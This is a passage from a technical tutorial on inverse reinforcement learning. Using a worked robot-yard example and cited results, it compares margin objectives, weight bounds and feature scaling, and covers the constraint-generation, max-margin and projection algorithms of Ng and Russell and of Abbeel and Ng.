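A sum also depends on how often each policy appears in it. If the grass route is listed twice, weights of (1, −1, −1) score 6 + 6 + 3 − 8 = 7, while (0, −1, −1) scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5, so the wrong reward now scores higher even with the factor of 2. The second copy adds no information about the expert, whose behaviour is optimal under the same weights as before.

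| Routes on the list | Best weights (road, grass, puddle) | Score | Result for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each once | (0, −1, −1) | 3 | Ties with the long road |
| Grass route twice | (1, −1, −1) | 7 | Loses to the long road by 4 |
| Long road twice | (−0.5, −1, −1) | 4 | Ties with the grass and puddle routes |
| Grass route and long road twice | (0, −1, −1) | 5 | Ties with the long road |

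The road weight ranges from −0.5 to 1 even though the evidence doesn't change. Such repeats can easily arise because the method adds the best policy for its latest reward to the list in each round, and two similar rewards can have the same best policy. Repetition can also correct the error. Under the wrong reward in the second row, the best of these four routes is the long road. Adding it again gives the list in the last row, which returns the road weight to zero. If the procedure stops one round earlier, it returns the wrong reward.

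Raising the penalty factor c protects against only a limited number of copies. With n copies of the grass route and one each of the others, raising the road weight by h adds (4n + 2)h to the winning margins, so c must exceed n + 0.5 to keep the weight at zero (2.5 for two copies, 10.5 for ten). A very large c restores the strict requirement and its sensitivity to small estimation errors. Deleting exact duplicates is simple and would fix the second row of the table, but it would miss policies that differ by a fraction of a step, and two of those count almost as much as two copies.

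### Comparing actions at sampled states

Ng and Russell's second algorithm, for an observer who knows the expert's whole policy and the transition probabilities, scores actions at a sample S_0 of states instead of whole policies. In each sampled state s, it compares the average value of the next state after the expert's action a1 with the average value after each alternative action a. As Fischer sets it out, the objective is to maximise

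Σ_{s in S_0} min_{a ≠ a1} p(E[V(s′) | s, a1] − E[V(s′) | s, a])

with the same function p and the same bounds on the weights. V is the value under the expert's policy and s′ is the next state. These values are again weighted sums of separate totals for each feature, so the problem is still a linear programme. It needs one extra unknown per sampled state, and two inequalities for each alternative action there. A thousand states with four alternatives each give 8,000 inequalities, plus the bounds.

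The state version considers only single departures from the expert's policy, while the version for sampled trajectories gives more weight to policies that depart for longer. In the two rooms from the first section, where the expert always chooses A, an agent that chooses B once and then returns to the expert's policy receives R(A) − R(B) less reward at the next step. The trajectory version might instead compare the expert with a policy that always chooses B. Starting in A with γ = 0.9, that policy is worth 9 × (R(A) − R(B)) less than the expert's.

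The trajectory version does not cover parts of the environment that neither the expert nor any comparison policy reaches from the start. The state version can cover them, but it requires the observer to know what the expert would do there. It also weights a sampled state that the expert almost never visits as heavily as one the expert visits constantly. Its result depends on how the designer draws the sample, since many sampled states in one region have much the same effect as many copies of one comparison policy.

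Because the formula takes a minimum, only the closest alternative action in each state affects the score. Listing an alternative action twice therefore does not change the score.

### The worst-case objective

The same idea can be applied to whole policies by maximising the smallest margin instead of the sum:

maximise t subject to α·Δ_j ≥ t for every j, and −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for every i

This is a linear programme with only one unknown besides the weights, and it needs no penalty factor. Abbeel and Ng use the same objective but bound the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which makes the problem a quadratic programme. They note that this is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here the two groups are the expert's feature expectations and those of the comparison policies.

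In the yard, the margins over the puddle route and the long road determine the answer. Lowering the puddle weight can only help, so we set it to −1. The margin over the puddle route is then 2 × (road weight) + 1, and the margin over the long road is −4 × (road weight). The first rises with the road weight and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at a road weight of −1/6, where both margins are 2/3. The grass weight can be anything from −1 to −2/3, because the expert then beats the grass route by at least 2/3.

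The expert is now strictly better than all three rivals, and road steps have negative reward, as they do under the true reward. Listing the grass route more than once does not change the result. The ratios are still wrong, because a puddle step is as bad as six road steps under this reward and four under the true one. The true reward's smallest margin, after doubling, is only 0.4. The method also does not determine where the grass weight falls within its range, so two solvers may return different rewards.

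The worst-case score also gives a guarantee. If the smallest margin is at most t for all permitted weights, then under every permitted reward, including the unknown true one, at least one comparison policy comes within t of the expert. So whatever the true weights in the box are, at least one of the three routes in the yard falls short of the expert by no more than 2/3. Under the doubled true weights, that route is the puddle route, which falls short by 0.4. The summed score gives a looser limit. Its maximum over the three routes is 3, so when the expert beats them all, the average margin, and therefore the smallest, is at most 1.

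The worst-case objective works poorly when a rival matches the expert on every feature. Suppose the yard has a second six-step road route, with a difference vector of (0, 0, 0). Its margin is zero under any weights, so the smallest margin can never be positive. Every weight vector under which the expert is optimal, including (0, 0, 0), then gets the best possible score of zero. The summed objective only gains a term equal to zero, so it returns the same answer as before.

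Near-ties are harder to notice. If a small estimation error makes the second road route look 0.05 steps longer than the expert's, its difference vector becomes (−0.05, 0, 0). The worst-case objective then moves the road weight from −0.17 to −0.49 to raise the smallest margin to 0.02, and the expert barely beats the grass and puddle routes. The summed objective keeps the road weight at zero. Choi and Kim report a similar problem when the policy is known. Taking the smallest margin in each state may fail when there are several optimal policies, and they had more success adding up the margins over all alternative actions.

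However, their experiments with recorded behaviour mostly favour the worst-case approach. They tested both methods on five standard problems, with 2,000 trajectories for each experiment, and measured the learned policy's value under the true reward. Both methods matched the expert in a small maze and a 5 by 5 grid. The other three problems were Tiger, in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one; Heaven/Hell, in which it must find out which of two destinations carries a reward and which a penalty; and Rock Sample, in which a rover looks for valuable rocks with an imprecise sensor.

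| Problem | Features | Expert's value | Summed method | Worst-case method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 6 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| Heaven/Hell | 5 | 8.64 | 8.49 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 20 | 8.64 | 5.70 | 8.64 |
| Heaven/Hell | 80 | 8.64 | 8.47 | 8.64 |
| Rock Sample | 11 | 21.11 | 20.84 | 20.05 |
| Rock Sample | 17 | 21.11 | 20.83 | 20.62 |
| Rock Sample | 1,024 | 21.11 | −26.42 | 17.83 |

The summed method did slightly better in Rock Sample with few features but failed badly there with 1,024. Its failure in Heaven/Hell with 20 features is more informative, because those features can express the true reward exactly, so a missing feature cannot explain it. In a further test on the Tiger problem, averaged over 100 trials, the summed method needed more trajectories than the worst-case method to come close to the expert.

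These results do not isolate the effect of replacing a sum with a minimum, because the two methods also differ in other ways. Choi and Kim's summed method keeps each weight between −1 and 1, while their worst-case method limits the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The summed method also compares values at many points along the trajectories and penalises large rewards. From the rewards found along the way, one method selects the one with the smallest difference in value from the expert, and the other selects the one with the smallest difference in feature expectations. Choi and Kim attribute the gap in performance mainly to this difference in selection, since weights far from the true ones can still make two policies look almost equal in value.

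The worst-case objective seems the better choice when the list of comparison policies may contain repeats, provided that the designer first removes policies that tie with the expert. The summed objective is safer when near-ties are common and the estimates are noisy, because the result doesn't depend on a single comparison. Anyone who uses it should check the individual margins as well as the total. In the yard example, listing the grass route twice raises the total from 3 to 7, but the separate margins show that the expert still scores lower than the long road.

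## Bounding the weights

Both the summed and the worst-case objective need a limit on the size of the weights, because doubling every weight doubles the score. In the yard, weights of (0, −1, −1) score 3, (0, −10, −10) score 30 and (0, −1000, −1000) score 3,000, although all three rank the routes in the same order. Without a limit, any weights with a positive score can be scaled up to score higher, so the linear programme has no finite maximum.

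If no weights have a positive score, the programme has a maximum even without a bound, but that maximum is useless. Suppose there are only two comparison policies, one with one more road step than the expert and one with one fewer. Any non-zero road weight makes the expert score higher than one policy and lower than the other by the same amount, and the shortfall counts double. The best possible score is therefore zero, which the zero reward attains.

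The finite-state algorithm, which gives every state its own reward, has the same problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add the constraint R(s) ≤ R_max to solve it. The limit has to apply to the absolute value of the reward, as it does in Ng and Russell's version. With only an upper limit, the gap between the two rooms could still grow without bound as the reward of room B falls.

For linear rewards, Ng and Russell use the box bound, which keeps every weight between −1 and 1. The number 1 is arbitrary, because a limit of 5 would return the same weights multiplied by five. Zhu and colleagues make this point about R_max and tell users to pick any positive number they like. (They use 100.)

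### Which rewards the box allows

Any weights that aren't all zero fit in the box once we divide them by their largest absolute value. For example, (30, −2, 700) becomes (0.043, −0.003, 1). So the bound alone limits only the scale of the reward. It still allows rewards under which the expert does badly, as well as the zero reward.

The bound still affects which reward is selected, because the edge of the box is farther away in some directions than in others. With 15 features, a weight vector with only one nonzero weight can have a length of at most 1, while one with 15 weights of equal size can reach √15, or about 3.9. The best score in any direction is the score at length 1 in that direction multiplied by the distance to the edge. This favours rewards whose weights all have about the same size.

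In the yard, weights of length 1 score 2.24 in the direction (0, −2, −1) and 2.12 in the direction (0, −1, −1). The box allows a length of up to 1.12 in the first direction, for a score of 2.5, and up to 1.41 in the second, for a score of 3. The highest-scoring weights in the box are therefore equal for grass and puddles, even though the first direction scores higher at equal length.

### Weights at the edge of the box

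Suppose there is a single comparison policy with difference vector Δ. The margin is α_1Δ_1 + … + α_dΔ_d, and the box limits each weight separately, so we can maximise each term on its own. The best weight is 1 where Δ_i is positive and −1 where it is negative, which makes each term equal to |Δ_i|. The largest margin is therefore |Δ_1| + … + |Δ_d|.

With only the grass route on the list, Δ is (4, −2, 0), and the best weights are 1 for road, −1 for grass and any value within the bounds for puddles, which give a score of 6. The road and grass weights have the same size, although the routes differ by 4 road steps and 2 grass steps. The road weight also has the wrong sign, and the long road scores 4 more than the expert's route under these weights. The puddle weight doesn't affect the score, so a solver may return −1, 0 or 1, and a reader might mistake a 0 for evidence that the expert doesn't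 mind puddles.

Something similar holds for longer lists. With d features and k comparison policies, where k is less than d, at least one of the best solutions has d − k or more weights at exactly 1 or −1. The proof is geometric:

1. The summed objective has a kink wherever a margin changes sign, which for policy j is the hyperplane α·Δ_j = 0. These k hyperplanes cut the box into flat-sided pieces, and the objective is linear on each piece.
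2. A linear function on a flat-sided piece reaches its maximum at a corner.
3. In d dimensions, a corner is a point where at least d independent flat surfaces meet. At most k of these are kink hyperplanes, so at least d − k are faces of the box.
4. Each face fixes one weight at 1 or −1. Opposite faces never meet, so at least d − k different weights are at their limits.

With Abbeel and Ng's 15 driving features and four comparison policies, at least 11 weights would be at their limits in such a solution. A collision and a preference for the middle lane could easily have the same weight. In early rounds, the bound determines the sizes of most weights, so those sizes give no information about the expert's priorities. Each new comparison policy adds a kink, which allows one more weight to take an intermediate value.

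The worst-case objective adds one unknown, the smallest margin t, so when k ≤ d its linear programme has an optimal solution with at least d − k + 1 weights at their limits. The yard has three features and three routes, so at least one weight is at its limit in such a solution, and the puddle weight is at its limit of −1.

### Euclidean and L1 bounds

A Euclidean bound limits the length of the weight vector, √(α_1² + … + α_d²), to at most 1. An L1 bound limits the sum of the absolute values, |α_1| + … + |α_d|, to at most 1. With three features, the allowed weight vectors form a ball under the Euclidean bound and an octahedron with its corners on the axes under the L1 bound.

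For a single comparison policy, the best score under the Euclidean bound is the Euclidean length of Δ. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) shows this in terms of costs instead of rewards. The best weights point in the same direction as Δ, so they keep its proportions. Under the L1 bound, the best score is the largest |Δ_i|, which can be reached by putting all the weight on that feature. With only the grass route on the list, the Euclidean bound gives (0.89, −0.45, 0) and the L1 bound gives (1, 0, 0). Both sets of weights reward road steps, as the weights under the box bound do.

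The results with all three comparison routes are as follows.

| Bound | Summed objective (road, grass, puddle) | Worst-case objective |
|---|---|---|
| Box | (0, −1, −1) | (−0.167, between −1 and −0.667, −1) |
| Euclidean | (0, −0.894, −0.447) | (−0.137, −0.549, −0.824) |
| L1 | (0, −1, 0) | (−0.091, −0.364, −0.545) |

The true weights are (−0.1, −0.5, −0.4), so a grass step is slightly worse than a puddle step. With the summed objective, the two are equally bad under the box bound, grass is twice as bad as puddles under the Euclidean bound, and puddles don't matter under the L1 bound. With the worst-case objective and the Euclidean bound, a puddle is one and a half times as bad as grass. The expert's behaviour is the same in every case, so the differences in ranking come from the choice of objective and bound.

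Under the Euclidean bound, the grass and puddle weights have the same ratio as the grass and puddle steps in the sum of the difference vectors, (2, −2, −1), which gives the factor of two. The L1 bound puts all the weight on grass for the same reason.

The worst-case objective depends less on the bound in this example. The L1 and Euclidean bounds give weights that are multiples of each other, and the box allows weights in the same direction, with a grass weight of −0.667. This is because the expert can beat each route by at least t only if the road weight is at most −t/4, the grass weight at most −t and the puddle weight at most −1.5t. The smallest weights that meet these conditions are the same whichever way we measure size.

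Abbeel and Ng use the L1 bound in their theory, to keep every reward between −1 and 1, and the Euclidean bound in their algorithm. The switch is safe because any weights within the L1 bound are also within the Euclidean bound. A policy that comes close to the expert under every reward the Euclidean bound allows therefore also does so under every reward the L1 bound allows.

### Feature units as hidden bounds

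The effect of a bound on the weights depends on the units of the features. If the designer of the yard example records each puddle step as 10 instead of 1, perhaps as a depth in centimetres, the difference vector for the puddle route becomes (2, 0, −10). Under the box, the summed objective still returns (0, −1, −1), but each puddle step now lowers the reward by 10 and each grass step by only 1. Recording each puddle step as 1 and letting its weight range from −10 to 10 would have produced the same reward.

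| Bound | Puddle step relative to a grass step, recorded as 1 | Recorded as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | Equally bad | 10 times as bad |
| Euclidean | Half as bad | 50 times as bad |
| L1 | No penalty | Only puddles have a penalty |

The Euclidean bound magnifies the effect of changing units. The larger numbers make the puddle weight ten times as large relative to the grass weight, and each puddle step also counts as ten units, so the ratio of puddle reward to grass reward per step changes by a factor of 100.

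With the worst-case objective and the Euclidean bound, a puddle step remains 1.5 times as bad as a grass step in either unit, because three equal margins fix the ratios between three weights. This ratio may not stay the same across units when there are fewer comparison policies than features. With a single comparison policy, the two objectives return the same weights as long as some allowed weights give the expert a higher reward than that policy, so the worst-case result depends on the units as much as the other objective's result does.

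Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee contains a hidden assumption about feature scales. Under the guarantee, a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's has a value within ε of the expert's, for any true weights within the bound. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1) and the learned policy's are (−0.01, 1). If the two features matter equally, the learned policy achieves 99 per cent of the expert's value. If a unit of the first feature matters a thousand times as much as a unit of the second, the true weights at length 1 are about (1, 0.001). The expert's value is then 0.001 and the learned policy's is −0.009. The shortfall is still only 0.01, as guaranteed, but that is ten times the expert's value. The guarantee is therefore correct, but it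 is useful only if the designer has chosen units in which the important features have reasonably large differences.

Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect on 10 by 10 grids with five randomly constructed features, using ten expert trajectories of 100 steps. They multiplied the features by a random matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so each new feature was a mixture of the old ones and the true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features. They measured error as the squared difference between the action probabilities of the learned policy and the expert's, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. For Abbeel and Ng's worst-case algorithm, the average error rose from 0.047 to 0.070. For Neu and Szepesvári's own algorithm, which adjusts the reward until the resulting policy matches the expert's actions, it fell from 0.005 to 0 to four decimal places. Their algorithm uses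 natural gradients, which choose each step by its effect on the policy, so in principle its path doesn't depend on how the designer expresses the features.

These numbers support the argument less strongly than the algebra does. The worst-case algorithm's error with the original features had a standard deviation of 0.148, several times the increase. The error measure is also close to what the gradient algorithm minimises, while the worst-case algorithm targets the policy's value. Policies that take different actions can have the same value. The random matrix mixes the features as well as rescaling them. Neu and Szepesvári did not test the box bound, but the yard example shows that it has the same weakness.

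A designer can reduce the problem by putting the features on a common scale. Multiplying every feature by the same constant doesn't change the direction of the weights, so only the features' relative units matter. Abbeel and Ng require features between 0 and 1, which removes the difference between measuring in centimetres and in metres. If a feature is never negative, dividing it by its maximum is enough. Subtracting a constant from a feature doesn't change the ranking of policies when they all run forever, but it can change it in the yard, where the routes differ in length.

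Another option is to divide each feature by the spread of its expected totals over a fixed set of reference policies. The spreads over the four routes are 8 for road, 2 for grass and 1 for puddles. After this division, the summed objective under the box is equivalent to weights of (0, −0.5, −1) per original step. Recording a puddle as 10 would no longer change the result, because the spread would also be ten times as large. But the result is further from the truth than before, since it makes a puddle step twice as bad as a grass step. Dividing by the spread makes the answer independent of the units by assuming that every feature matters equally over its whole range.

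If the designer knows roughly how much each feature could matter, it is better to give each weight its own limit. Either way, it makes sense to rerun the method with each feature's unit doubled and then halved, because any conclusion that changes depends on the bound.

### Bounds that assume the signs of the weights

A simplex bound requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, as in the linear programme of Syed and colleagues and earlier work by Syed and Schapire. Unlike the box, it excludes some rewards, because rescaling can't make a negative weight positive. The designer therefore has to know the sign of every weight in advance. With 15 non-zero weights, the simplex allows only one of the 32,768 possible combinations of signs. It also excludes the zero reward, whose weights don't sum to 1.

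The yard's features are negative step counts, so positive weights act as penalties. If only the grass route is on the list, the simplex puts all the weight on grass and none on road. The other three bounds all rewarded road steps at this stage. Knowing the signs of the weights prevents this mistake, but comparing with the grass route alone cannot.

If the designer gets the signs wrong and uses positive step counts, every permitted reward function rewards the robot for walking. The highest possible value of the smallest margin is then −0.36, so under every permitted reward function the expert scores at least 0.36 below some other route. This negative value is a useful warning. It could not occur under the box, which allows zero weights, and these always give a worst-case score of zero.

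Knowing the signs of the weights can also lead to a policy better than the expert's. Suppose the expert crosses the yard with eight road steps, one grass step and one puddle step, when a six-step road is available. The short road saves two road steps, one grass step and one puddle step, so it lowers the total penalty by at least 1 under any penalties that sum to 1. This guarantee doesn't hold for the box, which also permits positive rewards for each step. Syed and colleagues describe the possible improvement as a kind of insurance against bad experts.

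Ho and colleagues also point out that the simplex makes computation easier. Under the simplex, the largest advantage of one policy over another is always attained with all the weight on a single feature, so checking each feature in turn is enough. Under the Euclidean bound, the weights that maximize the advantage can point in any direction, so no finite list of candidates covers them all.

Adding the negative of each feature removes the assumption about signs. If feature i has weight u_i and its negative has weight v_i, the combined weight is u_i − v_i, which can have either sign. The u's and v's still sum to 1, so the absolute values of the combined weights sum to at most 1. Any weights within that limit are possible, because spare weight can be split equally between a feature and its negative so that it cancels. The simplex with negated features is therefore equivalent to the L1 bound,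 and it allows the zero reward again.

### The L1 penalty in the finite-state algorithm

The finite-state algorithm's penalty on large rewards is their L1 norm multiplied by a coefficient λ. As Fischer sets it out, Ng and Russell maximise

(total gap between the expert's action and the next-best action) − λ(|R_1| + … + |R_N|)

among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. If λ is above a threshold λ_0, the best reward is zero everywhere. Fischer recommends a value just below λ_0, which gives the simplest reward that isn't zero.

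We can work out the threshold by adding a room C to the two-room example. The agent can still choose any room next, and the expert still always chooses A. The gap in each room is R(A) minus the larger of R(B) and R(C), so over three rooms the objective is

3 × (R(A) − max(R(B), R(C))) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|)

Raising R(A) by 1 adds 3 to the objective before the penalty and λ to the penalty. Lowering both R(B) and R(C) by 1 also adds 3, but it adds 2λ to the penalty because both have to fall together. With R_max = 1, the solution depends on λ as follows.

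| λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards are equivalent, because doubling (1, 0, 0) and subtracting 1 from every room gives (1, −1, −1). Here the penalty only selects the simpler of two descriptions of the same preferences, until it becomes large enough to reduce the reward to zero. The threshold for this is 2 with two rooms and 3 with three, so a value of λ that works in one environment may return zero in another.

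Zhu and colleagues derive a general formula that takes the slope of the total gap with respect to each state's reward, at the zero reward, and returns the largest absolute value. If the gap has a kink at zero, several sets of slopes are possible, and the formula uses the one whose largest absolute value is smallest. In the three-room example, the slope for A is 3 and a total slope of −3 is shared between B and C, so the formula gives 3. If λ is at least this large, no small change from the zero reward can increase the total gap by more than the penalty, and because the objective is concave, no large change can either.

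A λ at the formula's value always produces the zero reward, but a much smaller λ may also do so, because the slopes don't account for the requirement that the expert's policy be optimal. Suppose the agent can only move to A or B, and the expert moves to A when in A or C but stays in B when in B. These choices are all optimal only if A and B have equal rewards, so every permitted reward has a total gap of zero. Any positive λ therefore produces the zero reward, while the formula gives a threshold of 10 for γ = 0.9.

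Zhu and colleagues find the threshold by bisection. They solve the problem at the midpoint of a range of values for λ. If the best score is zero, they continue with the lower half, and otherwise with the upper half, until the range is narrow enough. The search includes the optimality requirement, so it doesn't have the weakness of the formula. However, their published search code also requires every reward to be non-negative, unlike their main programme. This restriction can only lower the threshold, so it would need to be removed to find the right threshold when negative rewards are allowed.

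Ng and Russell's linear programme for recorded trajectories has no such penalty, and adding one would not necessarily help, because the simpler reward could omit something the expert cares about. In the yard example, adding an L1 penalty while keeping the box constraint would leave the weights at (0, −1, −1) for λ below 1, remove the puddle weight for λ between 1 and 2, and remove the grass weight as well for λ above 2. The puddle weight goes first because the three comparisons differ by only one puddle step in total.

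### Fixing the margin instead of the size

For finite problems, Komanduru and Honorio fix the margin and minimise the reward's L1 size, |R_1| + … + |R_N|. They require the expert's action to beat every alternative by at least 1 in every state, which rules out the zero reward, and there is no λ to choose. Dividing the solution by its L1 size gives a reward that maximises the smallest gap under an L1 bound of 1, so the method is equivalent to optimising a worst-case objective. In the three-room example, the method returns (1, 0, 0).

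The disadvantage is that there may be no solution. If the expert is indifferent between two actions that lead to the same place, no reward can separate them by 1, and the programme fails. This failure is easier to notice than a zero reward, but it leaves the designer without a reward function.

The size of the solution also shows how much error in the transition probabilities the reward can tolerate. Each gap is a weighted sum of the rewards, with coefficients calculated from the transition probabilities. If every coefficient is within ε of its true value, each gap is off by at most ε times the L1 size of the reward. The estimated gaps are all at least 1, so the expert remains optimal under the true probabilities as long as this bound is at most 1, which allows a larger ε when the reward is smaller.

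Komanduru and Honorio turn this into a guarantee. Let β be the largest possible value of the smallest true gap when the reward has L1 size 1. A suitable reward of size 1/(β − ε) then always exists, and the solution can't be larger than that, so an error of up to β/2 in the coefficients is harmless. For a fixed discount factor, the number of samples needed to keep the error that small grows roughly with the square of the number of states and with 1/β². If the expert's action is barely better than an alternative in some state, β is very small and the number of samples needed is very large.

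Komanduru and Honorio compared this formulation with Ng and Russell's on 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and again with seven of each. Both methods received the same estimated transition probabilities. A result counted as a success if the expert's policy was optimal for the returned reward under the true transition probabilities. With enough samples, their method succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often.

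A likely reason is that Ng and Russell's programme allows gaps of zero in some states if that increases the total. A slight error in the probabilities can make a zero gap negative, whereas a gap of 1 leaves room for error. If so, the advantage comes from requiring a gap in every state rather than from the L1 norm, and a box bound with a worst-case objective might work as well. The problems were also easy in some respects. Komanduru and Honorio had checked that each allowed a strict gap, and with γ = 0.1, rewards more than a step or two ahead hardly counted.

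## Generating comparison policies and deciding when to stop

Scoring needs a list of comparison policies, but there are too many policies to list them all. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, with four actions in each of 16,384 cells, there are about 10^9864 policies that always take the same action in the same cell. Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories therefore starts with one random policy. In each round, it fits weights to the current list, uses a planner to find the best policy for the resulting reward, and adds that policy to the list.

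Lecture slides from Brown University classify this as constraint generation, a common way to handle an optimisation problem with too many constraints to write down. The method solves the problem with a few constraints, finds another that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. Here, a violated constraint corresponds to a policy that scores higher than the expert under the current weights. If the expert is optimal under the true reward, such a policy is a counterexample that proves the current weights are wrong.

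Apart from the random first policy, each policy is on the list because it was best under some earlier guess at the reward, so the list is not a neutral sample of policies. A high average margin over the list therefore doesn't mean that the expert beats most policies by that much. The list also depends on the errors in the early reward guesses, and because the objective sums over the list, the weights depend on those errors too.

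### The loop in the yard

Suppose the random first policy in the yard is the grass route. As before, the best weights in the box are 1 for road and −1 for grass, and the puddle weight can take any allowed value. Under these weights, the long road scores 10 and the expert's route scores 6, so the planner returns the long road.

With both routes on the list, the grass weight stays at −1. Every road weight from −0.5 to 0 now gives the same score of 2, because whatever the expert gains over one route it loses against the other. The puddle weight is still free, since neither route goes through a puddle. What happens next depends on how the solver breaks these ties:

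- If it returns (−0.5, −1, 1), the puddle route is worth −1 and the expert's route −3, so the planner finds the puddle route.
- If it returns (−0.25, −1, −1), the expert's route is the best of the four. The planner finds no counterexample, and the loop can stop without ever having compared the expert with the puddle route.

In the first case, all three comparison routes are now on the list, which again gives weights of (0, −1, −1) and a tie between the expert's route and the long road. The loop could correct the earlier weights only because some route scored strictly higher than the expert's under them. No route does now, so the loop stops with a reward that ignores distance.

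The starting policy also affects which road weights tie. If the loop starts with the puddle route, the long road again comes second, but the tied weights range from −1 to −0.5 instead of from −0.5 to 0.

The method has to keep the old routes on the list, because with only the latest one it could alternate between two routes for ever. If the list held only the long road, the road weight would be −1 and the other two weights would be free. If the solver set those two to 0, the planner would return the four-step grass route. If the list then held only the grass route, the road weight would be 1 again and the planner would return the long road. The expert's route would score lower than the planner's every time. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the same failure in a game, where a player who only answers the opponent's last move can loop indefinitely.

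### A continuous grid

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* tests the full loop on a continuous version of a 5 by 5 grid. The agent moves around a 1 by 1 square, and each action moves it 0.2 in one of four directions, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in a 0.2 by 0.2 square in one corner and 0 elsewhere. Reaching the corner doesn't end the run, so the agent can stay there and keep collecting reward. With two-dimensional bell-shaped functions as features, the loop produced reasonable rewards.

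This was a fairly easy case. The corner covers 4 per cent of the area, so a policy that wanders evenly spends about 4 per cent of its time there, while the expert goes to the corner and stays. The first comparison is therefore enough to give positive weights to the bumps near the corner and negative weights to most of the others. Later counterexamples mainly have to correct the border. The test is less informative about rewards that balance several considerations, as the yard's does.

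The Brown University slides describe Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step. Ng and Russell gave no limit on the number of rounds. Abbeel and Ng changed the score and the shape of the bound on the weights, and could then prove that the loop ends.

### The max-margin and projection algorithms

Abbeel and Ng give two versions of the loop. One, the max-margin algorithm, follows the same rounds as Ng and Russell's but fits the weights with the worst-case objective and limits their Euclidean length to 1. The algorithm stops if t, the expert's smallest margin under the fitted weights, is at most a chosen tolerance ε. Otherwise, the planner finds the best policy under these weights, the algorithm adds it to the list, and the next round begins.

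Each policy can be plotted as a point in d-dimensional space, with its feature expectations as coordinates. Mixtures of the policies on the list fill the region between their points. As long as the expert's point μ_E lies outside this region, t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture, and the weight vector points from that mixture towards μ_E. Each new policy extends the region in that direction.

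The projection algorithm avoids the quadratic programme that the max-margin algorithm solves in each round. It keeps only one mixture, whose feature expectations are m, and begins with the first policy's. When the planner returns a policy with feature expectations μ, the algorithm draws a line from m through μ and moves m to the point on it that is closest to the expert:

m_new = m + [(μ − m)·(μ_E − m) / (μ − m)·(μ − m)] (μ − m)

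The next weight vector is μ_E − m_new, and t is its length. The algorithm needs no solver apart from the planner. Starting from the grass route in the yard, it runs as follows.

| Round | Weights (road, grass, puddle) | t | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −2, 0) | 4.47 | Long road |
| 2 | (−0.24, −0.94, 0) | 0.97 | Puddle route |
| 3 | (0.22, −0.75, −0.21) | 0.81 | Long road |
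| 4 | (−0.13, −0.69, −0.19) | 0.72 | Puddle route |
| 5 | (0.09, −0.61, −0.27) | 0.68 | Long road |
| 6 | (−0.10, −0.58, −0.26) | 0.65 | Expert's route |
| 7 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | All tie |

The road weight changes sign in every round until the sixth, because a single mixture represents three separate routes poorly. The max-margin algorithm keeps all three and reaches the expert's route in its third round. This advantage doesn't carry over to larger problems. Abbeel and Ng compared the two algorithms on their 128 by 128 grids, using all 64 features and the expert's exact feature expectations. Averaged over 40 runs, the two approached the expert at similar rates, and the projection algorithm did slightly better.

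### How many rounds the loop can take

For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after at most

O(d / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(d / ((1 − γ)ε)))

rounds. (They write k for the number of features.) The proof measures how much closer the mixture gets to the expert in each round:

1. The weights point from the current mixture to the expert. The planner's new policy is the best one under these weights, so it scores at least as high as the expert, which means that it lies at least as far in that direction.
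2. The line from the mixture to the new policy therefore passes closer to the expert than the mixture itself does.
3. No two policies are more than √d/(1 − γ) apart, which limits how sharply the line can miss the expert. While the distance is still above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √(d / (d + (1 − γ)²ε²)).
4. The first distance is also at most √d/(1 − γ), so one can count how many such reductions bring it down to ε.

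For 15 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the reduction is only 0.03 per cent per round, and the bound is about 11,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a planning problem. The yard example took six rounds, and Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiment for 30. The bound mostly shows that the loop can't run for ever or take exponentially long.

### A guarantee about the policy

When the loop stops with t ≤ ε, the worst-case guarantee is that some policy on the list falls short of the expert by no more than ε. Which policy this is depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. A person can look at the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably, or a quadratic programme can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to the expert's. These are within ε of the expert's, so the mixture's value is too.

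With d reward features, any mixture of policies has an equivalent that uses at most d + 1 of them. With 15 features, a person would therefore have to inspect at most 16 policies, however many rounds the loop ran.

A mixture can match the expert on average without matching it on any one crossing. If a yard had a two-step road and a ten-step road, a robot that chose between them by coin toss would average six road steps, like the expert, but would never take exactly six. The mixture and the expert have the same value because the reward is linear in the step counts. The mixture may not be acceptable to someone who cares about every crossing and not just the average.

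Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward, and that its performance depends only on matching the expert's feature expectations. The expert doesn't have to be optimal, since any behaviour has feature expectations to match.

### Five styles of driving

The simulated car in Abbeel and Ng's experiment drives at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a collision. Its five actions are steering into one of three lanes and driving on the verge to the left or right. One of the two researchers gave the two-minute demonstrations. The planner solved a simplified version with a finite number of states, and after 30 rounds a person chose a policy by inspection.

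The "nice" driver avoids collisions and prefers the right lane, and the figures for this style appeared earlier. The other four drivers behave as follows:

- "Nasty" hits as many cars as possible.
- "Right lane nice" stays in the right lane but leaves the road to avoid cars there.
- "Right lane nasty" drives on the right verge and returns to the road to hit cars in the right lane.
- "Middle lane" stays in the middle lane and ignores all other cars.

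| Style | Feature | Expert | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
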